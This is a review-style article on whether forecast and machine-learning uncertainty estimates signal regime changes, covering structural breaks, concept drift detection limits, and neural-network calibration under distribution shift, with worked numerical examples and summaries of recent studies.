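1 + 0.02 × 0.5² × 4² = 1.08

The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.04. If the sizes are normal, the 90% interval grows from ±1.645 to about ±1.68, and its coverage after the fall from 2 to −2 improves from 36% to about 37%. The increase is the same in every period, whether or not a break is near, so it can't signal one. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation for a forecast twenty periods ahead rises from 1.15 to about 2.7.

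After a break, the model can update its probabilities from the outcomes, but one ordinary miss changes them little. An error of −2 raises the probability that a break has just occurred from 2% to only about 4%.

### What would make the intervals widen in time

Uncertainty can rise just before a break only if the probability of a break changes over time and something observable predicts that change. Pesaran and colleagues suggest letting the probability depend on variables that track, for instance, the likelihood of an oil price shock.

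Such an indicator would have to be very accurate to widen the intervals much. If p is the probability of a break next period, the variance in the example is 1 + 4p. An indicator that raised p from 2% to 10% would increase the standard deviation only from 1.04 to 1.18. To increase it to 2, the indicator would have to raise p to 75%. By Bayes' rule, it would then have to be about 147 times as common before a break as at other times. Even an indicator that preceded every break could appear in no more than about 0.7% of other periods. The requirement would be less strict if the shift were larger.

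Economists have looked for suitable information outside the usual economic data. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, in a chapter on forecasting breaks, propose using legislative changes, acts of terrorism and other events, and think forecasters could foresee some breaks this way. Hendry and Mizon add internet search data and prediction markets, but warn that none of these sources will necessarily help in a given case.

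Knowing what causes breaks isn't enough to forecast them either. Hendry and Mizon point out that oil prices help explain past inflation but are at least as hard to forecast as inflation. Some causes may also become visible only once the shift is under way. Hendry is sceptical of the composite leading indicators that economists publish to predict turning points. The indicators' components need not shift with the economy, so adding them to a model could make its forecasts worse.

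### Corrections after a break

Forecasters can also repair their forecasts after a break. One common method is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the model has just overpredicted by 2, the forecaster lowers the next forecast by 2. The corrected forecast's error is the difference between two successive errors of the original model, so a constant error of −2 cancels out.

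Another method is differencing, which removes the long-run mean from the forecast. The simplest version uses the latest outcome as the forecast for the next period. A forecaster can also keep more of the model and predict that the next change will be r times the last one. In the running example, this second version gives the same forecasts as intercept correction.

| | Original model | Intercept correction | Latest outcome |
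|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1 period after the break | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 periods after | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 periods after | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 periods after | −2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation of errors without a break | 1 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

All three methods miss the break by the same amount. Clements and Hendry accept this limit and write that differencing "closely tracks outcomes after the event". Differencing works because the latest outcome already reflects the new mean and the effect of any variable the model leaves out, even if the forecaster is unaware of them.

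Intercept correction doubles the variance of the forecast error, because each forecast error now contains two random errors, e(t) − e(t−1). In the example, its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the original model in a stable period and 5 after the break. It therefore reduces mean squared error only when the average error is larger than σ, which here means a shift of more than 2 in the long-run mean. Averaging the last four errors lowers the variance from 2 to 1.25, but the bias takes four periods to disappear after the first miss. The correction also carries any single extreme outcome into the next forecast.

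Hendry and Mizon tested differencing on Japanese exports from July 2008 to June 2011, a period that includes their collapse in the financial crisis. Their original model predicted the annual change in the logarithm of exports from its own recent values. Its forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. The root-mean-square error was 0.124, more than three times the model's standard deviation of 0.039 in the training period. Differencing reduced the error to 0.098, though the forecasts overshot at turning points.

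The differenced model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.0755 in the earlier data, so its crisis errors were only about 1.3 times as large as usual. Intervals based on that figure would have been much closer to the right width during the crisis, but almost twice as wide as the original model's in ordinary times. They also would not have signalled the start of the crisis.

### Models with an explicit break

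Whether a process has a break depends partly on the model. Clements and Hendry give the example of a model with a variable that equals 0 before the break date and 1 after it. If that variable captures the break correctly, the model's parameters are constant throughout, so there is no break relative to that model.

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) develops a more flexible version for proportions that add up to one. The model describes a break by which proportions gain or lose, how large the shift is, and when and how fast it happens. A smooth curve between 0 and 1 controls the timing, so the change can be gradual. The spread of the outcomes can change along the same curve, so the intervals can widen or narrow after the break as well as move.

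Katz, who works at Airbnb, tested the model on the company's data from the COVID-19 pandemic. One test covered the delay between a booking and the recognition of its fee in four regions, where the shift continued in one direction. The model's 80% intervals contained 79.6% of outcomes, compared with 66.1% for a simpler model with a separate adjustment for each period. The two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate.

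The advantage disappeared in the length-of-stay data, where part of the shift reversed. The explicit-break model's 80% intervals contained 85.7% of outcomes, and the simpler model's contained 83.0%. The simpler model also made better point forecasts in the region with the strongest reversal.

Katz's model needs the date of the break in advance. Its curve stays at zero until the last period before that date, so the intervals can't respond to the break any earlier. The model achieves good coverage because it describes a known break well while it unfolds.

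## Which changes leave a trained model's uncertainty untouched?

If outcomes change but the inputs don't, a model with fixed weights shows the same uncertainty as before, because it computes that uncertainty only from the inputs and its weights. This is true of both a small logit model and a large neural network. Some changes in the inputs also leave the uncertainty unchanged, or even lower it.

### The impossibility argument

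A trained model attaches an uncertainty u(x) to each input x. This may be the width of an interval, the disagreement between several networks, or the entropy of a prediction, which is highest when the model gives every outcome the same probability. Once training ends, u is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same value.

Suppose a monitor combines the values of u for a batch of inputs into a statistic T, such as their average, and raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold c. The operator sets c so that batches from the old process cause a false alarm 5% of the time:

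Pr(T > c) = 5%

The probability of an alarm depends only on the function u and the distribution of the inputs. A pure concept shift changes P(y|x) but neither of these, so the probability stays at 5%. An alarm therefore gives no information about whether such a shift has occurred. Larger batches or a better statistic wouldn't help, because the argument holds for any T.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) makes the argument for every statistic that depends only on the inputs, including the model's own predictions. Solozobov also suggests that disagreement between models might reveal a change even when the input distribution appears the same. That could work if the inputs have changed in a way that other monitors miss. If the distribution really is the same, disagreement between fixed models can't reveal the change, because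 it also depends only on the inputs.

### Default risk doubles

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% risk of default for every loan applicant. The risk then rises to 10% for everyone, but the applicants and their files stay the same, so the model still predicts 5%.

| | Model's figure, before and after | Correct figure after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk | 5% | 10% |
| Entropy per loan | 0.29 bits | 0.47 bits |
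| Expected defaults in 1,000 loans | 50 | 100 |
| 90% interval for defaults | 39 to 61 | 84 to 116 |

If defaults are independent, the chance that the actual number of defaults falls inside the model's interval is now less than 1 in 10,000. But a weekly uncertainty alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would go off about five times in 100 weeks, both before and after the change. Once the outcomes are known, about 170 loans would be enough, on average, to put the observed default rate three standard errors above 5%.

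Solozobov ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, fitting a logistic regression to loans from 2008 and using it to score the loans of each later year up to 2018. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 on. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the predicted risks, the entropy and the model's confidence, and the flips changed none of their values in any year. None of the monitors uses the outcomes, so this result was certain in advance and adds no independent evidence for the argument. Solozobov presents it as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors.

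### What breaks the argument

The argument assumes that the weights stay fixed. If the operator retrains the model on new outcomes, the function u changes and the uncertainty can respond. Retraining on new inputs alone doesn't have this effect. In *Model adaptation and unsupervised learning with non-stationary batch data*, Das, Lade and Srinivasan (2020) update a classifier on unlabelled batches, using its own predictions as labels. The new weights then depend only on the old model and the new inputs, so a pure concept shift can't affect them. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some change in the inputs, and that without it at least some cases would need labels.

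The argument also doesn't apply when the change shows up in the inputs, as it often does in practice. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that label-free detectors rely on inputs and concepts often changing together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise says these detectors work only when the inputs shift, whether or not the concept changes too. In the subprime case, the change could have shown up as a surge of applications without proof of income.

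*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a detector that tracks where unlabelled inputs fall relative to the classifier's decision boundary, which makes it less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the inputs. The evidence is still indirect, because a harmless movement of inputs towards the boundary could produce the same signal.

A change can also show up in the order of the inputs. Suppose the mix of applicants stays the same over the year, but similar applicants start to arrive in clusters. The average uncertainty of a weekly batch then varies more from week to week, and the alarm goes off more often. For a monitor that works on batches, the argument therefore holds only if the distribution of whole batches stays the same, not just the distribution of single inputs.

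Finally, past outcomes must not be among the inputs. Forecasting models usually break this condition, because they predict the next value of a series from earlier ones. A shift in the outcomes then shifts the inputs one period later, so the model's stated uncertainty can change, though the change may be tiny. In the earlier growth example, the model received the latest outcome every period, yet its stated standard deviation rose only from 1 to 1.06 after the long-run mean fell by four points. Pretrained time-series models take in a longer window, so more past outcomes can affect their intervals.

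### Changed inputs, unchanged confidence

Even when the inputs do change, the model may stay just as confident while being wrong. A proof in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple case. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is positive if both have the same sign. The first coordinate is always negative to begin with and always positive later. The labeling rule stays the same, so only the distribution of inputs changes.

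A linear classifier trained on the first period learns that a negative second coordinate means a positive label. In the second period, this rule is always wrong. The proof covers only the decision boundary, but with enough data, a logit model's confidence would depend only on the size of the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both periods. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 0% while the distribution of confidence stays the same. Monitoring the first coordinate would reveal the change almost immediately.

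Uncertainty can also fall during a harmful change, if the inputs shift towards cases where the model's uncertainty is low. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a 2% default risk and the other half 8%. The risk then doubles within each group, but the safer group grows to 90% of applicants. The model's average prediction drops from 5% to 2.6%, and the average variance it assigns to an outcome drops by almost half, from 0.047 to 0.025. The true default rate is now 5.2%, twice the prediction but close to the original 5%, so the lender would notice the problem only by comparing the default rate with the model's predictions.

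The unaltered Lending Club data show a similar mismatch between entropy and defaults. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average entropy rose from 0.611 in 2009 to 0.765 in 2013, while the default rate rose only from 13% to 16%. By 2017 the default rate had reached 27%, but the entropy had fallen to 0.716. Since the weights were fixed, the fall must have come from changes in the applicants' recorded characteristics. These data can't separate a concept shift from the effect of a different mix of borrowers, but after 2013 entropy moved in the wrong direction to warn of the rise in defaults.

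Sometimes unchanged uncertainty is the right response to a large change in the data. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated pairs of inputs x and outcomes y with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best prediction of y is then x/2, with an error variance of 0.75. After 10,000 pairs, the mean input jumped to 20 and the mean outcome to 10. The two sets of points don't overlap, but x/2 is still the best prediction, with the same error variance. The prediction intervals kept their average width and coverage.

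A test that checked how typical each outcome was for its input also detected no change, even though it used the observed outcomes. When both means moved to 2, a much smaller jump that breaks the old relationship, the same test found overwhelming evidence of a change. Solozobov cites this work as a formal version of the impossibility argument, but it describes the reverse case, in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) doesn't. The example also assumes that the forecaster knows the true relationship everywhere. A model trained on inputs near 0 would have to extrapolate to 20, so its uncertainty should be higher there.

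### Concept shifts that don't change the error rate

Tracking a classifier's error rate on observed outcomes can miss a change too. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, prove that a concept shift can leave the error rate the same even if the input distribution doesn't change. This happens when the shift corrects as many errors as it creates. Suppose a classifier is wrong about all of group A, which makes up 10% of cases, and right about everyone else. The correct labels then flip for group A and for an equally large group B. The classifier is now right about A and wrong about B, so its error rate is still 10%, although the correct label has changed for a fifth of all cases. Its uncertainty also stays the same because the input distribution hasn't changed.

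Lu and colleagues propose monitoring a "prediction uncertainty index", which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Despite its name, the index is a finer measure of error, and it doesn't contradict the impossibility argument because computing it requires the true label. They prove that if a suitably constructed histogram of the index stays the same, the error rate does too. The histogram can also change while the error rate stays the same, so the index can reveal changes that the error rate misses.

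In their proof, the model is wrong on half the cases in each of two windows, but its confidence is above 90% in the first and between 80% and 90% in the second. A fixed model's confidence can change like this only if the inputs change, so in this example a label-free monitor would detect the shift as well. The index can also miss changes. If the classifier is equally confident about groups A and B, their swap leaves the index's whole distribution unchanged. An analyst would have to compare errors within each group to find the change.

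Error rates can also rise when the best model hasn't changed. If the task in the loan example were to guess whether each borrower will repay, the best guess would be "repay" whether the default risk was 5% or 10%. A rise from 5% to 10% would double the error rate, but retraining couldn't improve the guesses. Hinder and colleagues show that if the lowest achievable error stays constant and the training method finds the best model when it has enough data, a change in error and a need to retrain reliably coincide.

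A later paper by the same group, *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023), concludes that no detector for concept shifts works on every possible data stream, even when outcomes are observed. Such a universal detector does exist for changes in the inputs, given enough data.

### Why epistemic uncertainty doesn't escape

Epistemic uncertainty is poorly suited to detecting a regime change because it measures doubt about which model best explains the training data, not about whether those data still apply.

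Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 similar loans, of which 500 defaulted. A Bayesian model with no strong prior assumptions would estimate a default rate of 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, giving a 90% range from 4.6% to 5.4%. This range is the epistemic uncertainty. If the true rate then jumps to 10%, about 23 standard deviations above the estimate, the range stays the same because it is calculated from the old records, which have not changed.

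A group of separately trained networks has the same limitation. Its epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the networks. If they all learned the same relationship from the old data, they still agree on the same inputs after that relationship changes.

A Bayesian model could also allow for future breaks, as Pesaran and colleagues' interest-rate model did. But without new outcomes, that allowance would be the same whether or not the default rate had changed.

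### Drift experiments with a model that keeps learning

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's uncertainty through input shifts and concept shifts. Their paper, *probly*, is about a Python library of the same name for measuring uncertainty. They used a synthetic stream of loan applications and a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, here ten. The forest made a prediction for each application, and the researchers recorded its uncertainty before the forest learned from the true label. They ran each scenario ten times with different random seeds.

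| What changed | How it changed | What the uncertainty did |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Abruptly | Epistemic uncertainty spiked slightly, then quickly subsided |
| Inputs only | Gradually, over 1,000 applications | Epistemic uncertainty barely changed |
| Approval rule only | Abruptly, to a rule the forest couldn't fully relearn | Uncertainty rose substantially |
| Approval rule only | Abruptly, to a simple rule | Epistemic uncertainty fell to zero as the forest learned the rule |

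In both input-shift scenarios, the applicants changed from people aged 40 or over earning at least $75,000 to younger people earning less. The abrupt change raised epistemic uncertainty only briefly, so a monitor that checked occasionally might have missed it. Aleatoric and total uncertainty stayed high for longer, which Hofman and colleagues attribute to random noise in the new group's labels. When the same change happened gradually, the forest probably learned about the new applicants as they arrived, which would keep its epistemic uncertainty from rising much.

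The rise after the third change is consistent with the impossibility argument, even though the inputs kept the same distribution, because the forest received the new labels. Its first prediction after the change still came from the old trees, so the uncertainty of that prediction had the same distribution as before. Uncertainty could rise only after the new labels had altered the trees. An ordinary error monitor would have had access to the same labels.

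In the fourth scenario, the rule changed completely, but epistemic uncertainty ended at zero. This was reasonable because the forest had learned the new rule, but it means a lasting concept shift need not raise uncertainty permanently.

Hofman and colleagues describe their case studies as illustrative and report no false alarm rates or detection delays for these streams. They also didn't compare their results with a forest whose weights were frozen. The distribution of that forest's uncertainty would have stayed exactly the same in the two scenarios where only the approval rule changed.

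## Does deep-learning uncertainty rise when the inputs change?

A neural network's uncertainty usually rises when it receives unfamiliar inputs, but by much less than its accuracy falls. The size of the rise depends partly on how the network computes its uncertainty. The evidence comes from input shifts, because a frozen network's uncertainty stays the same under a pure concept shift, where the correct outputs change but the inputs don't.

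### How networks compute uncertainty

A network that classifies images ends with one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = e^z(k) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(K))

For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest probability, 84%, is the network's confidence. The entropy is 0.76 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely classes.

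Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, the confidence in the example drops from 84% to 63%, and the ranking of the classes stays the same. Engineers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on held-out data with known labels. Those data normally come from the old process, and T stays fixed after it is chosen.

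Other methods combine several predictions. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during use, so repeated runs on the same input give different probabilities, and it averages them. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights.

Averaging also makes it possible to split the uncertainty in two. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) uses the common definition, in which total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction and aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. The difference between them measures disagreement and serves as the epistemic part. Here are two examples with an ensemble of two networks that tell cats from dogs:

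| | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total uncertainty | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar breed | 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The ensemble's average prediction is 50% for both images. For the blurred image, both networks give probabilities near 50%. For the unfamiliar breed, each network gives a fairly high probability to a different answer. If both had given 90% for "cat", their disagreement would have been zero even if the animal was a dog. For numerical predictions, variance replaces entropy, and the uncertainty is split in the same way as for forecasters' histograms.

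### The founding experiment

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of these methods under input shift. They trained networks on handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertising data, then tested them on altered inputs. The main tests used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and ImageNet with a thousand. The researchers distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set, all with the original labels.

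The study compared ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout (128 runs per image) and ensembles of ten networks. It also tested methods that learn a probability distribution over the weights, and versions that need less computation because they do this only for the last layer.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger, for every method the researchers tested. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images and right about 70% of them, the gap for that group is 20 points. The table gives the error in percentage points across the distorted test sets, a quarter of which had errors above the upper quartile.

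| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped most when the distortion was mild. Ensembles had by far the smallest errors on the hardest test sets and were also the most accurate. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from their size. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

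### Uncertainty rises, but too little

These calibration errors don't show whether uncertainty rose. If a network's confidence falls from 90% to 70% while its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, it has become badly calibrated even though its uncertainty has risen. As with intervals that are always too narrow, that rise could still be enough to trigger an alarm, but the stated probabilities wouldn't be accurate enough to act on.

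There is good evidence that uncertainty often rises when the inputs change. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on newsgroup posts about ten topics, then tested them on posts about ten other topics and on text from a different source. With most methods, entropy was highest for the different source, lower for the new topics, and lowest for the familiar ones. However, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new topics. There were also clear failures, with most of the networks trained on handwritten digits giving confident predictions for images that contained no digits.

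A physics study found a more favourable result. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained an ensemble on simulated detector timings from a quantum system with one physical parameter fixed at 1. As the researchers moved the parameter away from 1, the ensemble's uncertainty almost always increased, and the epistemic part was the most likely to increase.

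*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the shortfall more clearly, using satellite and aerial images. The researchers tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They froze the encoders, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and then added artificial clouds to the test images.

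Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the fifth. At the third level, the calibration error was 40 points for the satellite encoders and 24 for the ordinary ones, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Average confidence must therefore have been roughly 67%, down about 17 points from close to 84% on clean images, while accuracy fell by 50 points.

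Confidence also became less useful for identifying errors. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the clouds thickened.

Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 of them on multiple-choice questions with 19 kinds of image corruption. Entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more when corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one (0.106) than when the answer stayed right (0.029), as it should. But the published averages imply that when answers turned wrong, confidence averaged across before and after corruption was still 84%.

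*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) describes a more extreme failure. Qwen2-VL, a model with two billion parameters, identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options for each. Severe darkening and noise cut its accuracy from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance. The average probability it assigned to the words in its answers fell by only 5.7 percentage points, and its stated confidence fell by 2.9.

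At the previous level of darkness, accuracy was still 92%, and a random right answer had a higher word probability than a random wrong one 92% of the time. Under severe darkness, the right answer ranked higher only 62% of the time, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from chance.

### Why networks stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, gives almost certain predictions for extreme inputs. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input.

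Scaling an input up by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same linear function there, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues show that this happens in almost every direction.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is half the input's distance from the training data. Confidence is then 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. With temperature scaling at T = 2, confidence still approaches 100%, but it reaches 99.3% at a distance of 20 instead of 10. A logit model like the one for mortgages also becomes overconfident. If a characteristic with a nonzero weight takes an extreme enough value, the predicted risk approaches 0 or 100%, even if the training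 data contained no such loans.

Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because their outputs fade to zero away from the training examples, which leaves all classes about equally likely. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give equal probabilities for images of random noise, and this lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated real images too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that dominates far from the training data, with a proof that confidence in the original classes can't become arbitrarily high there.

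The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A better explanation for overconfidence about distorted images may be feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Suppose a network learns to tell lorries from cars by length alone. A bus then gets the same features as a lorry, and the final layer has no information that could lower its confidence. An ensemble wouldn't help if all its members relied on length.

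Ordinary training may encourage this. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to a known tendency of classifiers to give all images of one class nearly identical features. One remedy is to constrain the network so that distances between features stay in proportion to distances between inputs:

a × (distance between inputs) ≤ distance between features ≤ b × (distance between inputs)

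The lower limit, with a > 0, prevents different inputs from having the same features, so engineers can use an input's distance from the training features to measure how unfamiliar it is.

Lehmann and colleagues found a related pattern: corrupting images changed their features less in satellite encoders than in ordinary ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the features of clean and corrupted images scored about 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for ordinary ones. The satellite encoders lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary ones but stayed more confident. The researchers suggest that their features changed too little to lower the confidence of the classifier built on them. This is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, did not fit it. Its features also changed little, but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

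### Progress since 2019

Pretraining has improved calibration under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as X-rays from new scanners, tissue samples with different staining and photographs from new locations. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated after the shift than models trained from scratch. In a separate test, this improvement came from pretraining rather than model size.

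This is consistent with the poor results for satellite encoders. Lehmann and colleagues mostly compared pretrained encoders with each other, under harsher conditions, and the random-filter baseline had the largest calibration error under the heaviest cloud. But pretraining on satellite images gave no more protection than pretraining on ordinary photographs. The satellite encoders had larger calibration errors than the photograph encoders at every level of all three corruptions tested.

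Temperature scaling still fails in the way Ovadia and colleagues described. In the cloud test, it changed the satellite encoders' calibration error from 40.0 to 40.3 points. Ferdous shows how it can make calibration worse. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%, so the best temperature was 0.5, which raised its confidence. Under severe darkness, that temperature increased the calibration error from 65 to 76 points.

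Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, to the data used to choose the temperature. This improved the calibration of single models on shifted data, even for medical images, but often worsened it on familiar data, probably because it lowered confidence on all inputs. With two classes, changing the temperature never changes which inputs have the lowest confidence, so it can improve calibration after a shift without making shifted inputs easier to recognise.

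Replacing the final classifier has a similar drawback. Lehmann and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible classifiers instead of a single one. This roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6 to 10.8 points.

Progress on models that answer questions about images is harder to judge. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) found that three leading models of the time were overconfident in most tests, and that their estimates of their own uncertainty got worse as image corruption increased. Sui and colleagues and Ferdous took more detailed measurements, but on open models, most of them small, so their results may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026.

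### Are ensembles good enough?

The evidence still mostly supports ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, and that ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results overall. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), concludes that deep ensembles still set the standard, but says better theory is needed to explain how an ensemble's diversity relates to its calibration under shift.

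Ensembles did less well on some non-image data. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift in advertising data by replacing product and user categories with random ones. The median calibration error was 10.0 points for the ensemble and 9.7 for a single network, although the ensemble was better on most other measures.

In one study of real drug-discovery data, ensembles of neural networks improved calibration least where the inputs changed most. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, used company records from 15 kinds of laboratory test, training models on earlier compounds and evaluating them on later ones. Eight of the tests measured general properties such as solubility, and their compounds changed relatively little over time. On these, Bayesian neural networks or ensembles of 25 networks usually improved calibration.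 The other seven tests belonged to particular drug projects, where chemists moved from one family of compounds to another. On five of these, a single network was about as well calibrated as the ensemble.

More fundamentally, the ensemble members may stop disagreeing. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as networks get larger. This may be because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and two such averages differ little even if their parts differ a lot. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large models into smaller sub-models.

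*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports the same problem in networks for linked data, such as readings from connected traffic sensors. The ensemble members made nearly identical predictions even when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. The ensemble improved the score for its predicted probabilities by less than 3%. On traffic data, a different kind of model with much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the members' agreement wasn't justified.

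Ensembles that share components to save computation can have this problem by design. Lehmann and colleagues combined five classifiers that shared one frozen encoder. If the encoder gives a cloudy field the features of a lake, all five classifiers receive the same misleading features. These ensembles helped somewhat at the third cloud level, but with the Prithvi encoder they made calibration slightly worse at the fifth.

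*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared ensembles with other ways of estimating uncertainty in numerical predictions. In five of its seven datasets, the hardest test required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. The hardest tests in the other two involved a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter. Eleven methods always gave an interval. On these tests, their 95% intervals contained the true value between 40% and 75% of the time, depending on the method, when averaged across the datasets.

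The methods failed in different ways. Decision-tree models kept the same interval width beyond the training range, because their predictions are constant there. Gaussian processes widened their intervals by an amount that depended on a modelling choice made in advance, and sometimes needed intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes to achieve full coverage. Ensembles gave wider intervals to the predictions with larger errors, but the intervals were too narrow overall.

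This last failure is the least serious for detection. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable default if their members differ in more than the last layer, though the ensembles' predicted probabilities are much less reliable after a large shift.

### Artificial corruptions and real change

Blurring photographs differs from most regime changes because it affects every image at once and leaves the correct labels unchanged. A simple check of brightness or sharpness could also detect many of these corruptions without any uncertainty estimate, and Ferdous recommends such a check for dark images. Roschewitz and colleagues chose natural shifts because earlier work had shown that findings from artificial shifts don't always apply to natural ones.

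The main finding seems to carry over. Uncertainty estimates also got worse over time in drug discovery and in the engineering tests. The severity may not carry over, because experimenters can make artificial corruption as strong as they like. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in place, sensor and time, in which satellite models lost about 15% to 20% of their performance. This is far less than the loss under the artificial clouds, though EarthShift didn't measure confidence.

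Studies of natural shifts provide less evidence about whether uncertainty rises. Roschewitz et al. and Friesacher et al. mainly report calibration, which can get worse whether uncertainty rises too little, stays flat or falls.

Real changes can also be hard to see in the inputs. In the air-quality data, the model estimated carbon monoxide from cheap sensors, and the test began in December. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the range of the training data. But winter weather and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to the true concentration. This was largely a concept shift, which image corruptions that leave the labels unchanged can't test for.

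## Can uncertainty scores serve as an alarm without observed outcomes?

Uncertainty scores can raise an alarm before any outcomes arrive, but they can detect only changes that show in the inputs, and many of those changes don't reduce the model's accuracy. Even a modest rise in the scores is enough to raise an alarm if it is large compared with the usual variation between batches.

### Why a batch shows what one prediction can't

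Suppose a classifier's entropy averages 0.40 bits under the old process, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an input shift raises the average to 0.45. An operator could not detect the shift from a single prediction, because scores of 0.45 were already common. If the scores are roughly normal and the operator flags every score above the old 95th percentile, the share of flagged inputs rises only from 5% to about 8%.

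The average of a batch varies much less than a single score. For 400 inputs its standard deviation is 0.20/√400 = 0.01, so the same rise is five standard errors. For 20 inputs the standard deviation is 0.045, so the rise is only about one standard error and would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

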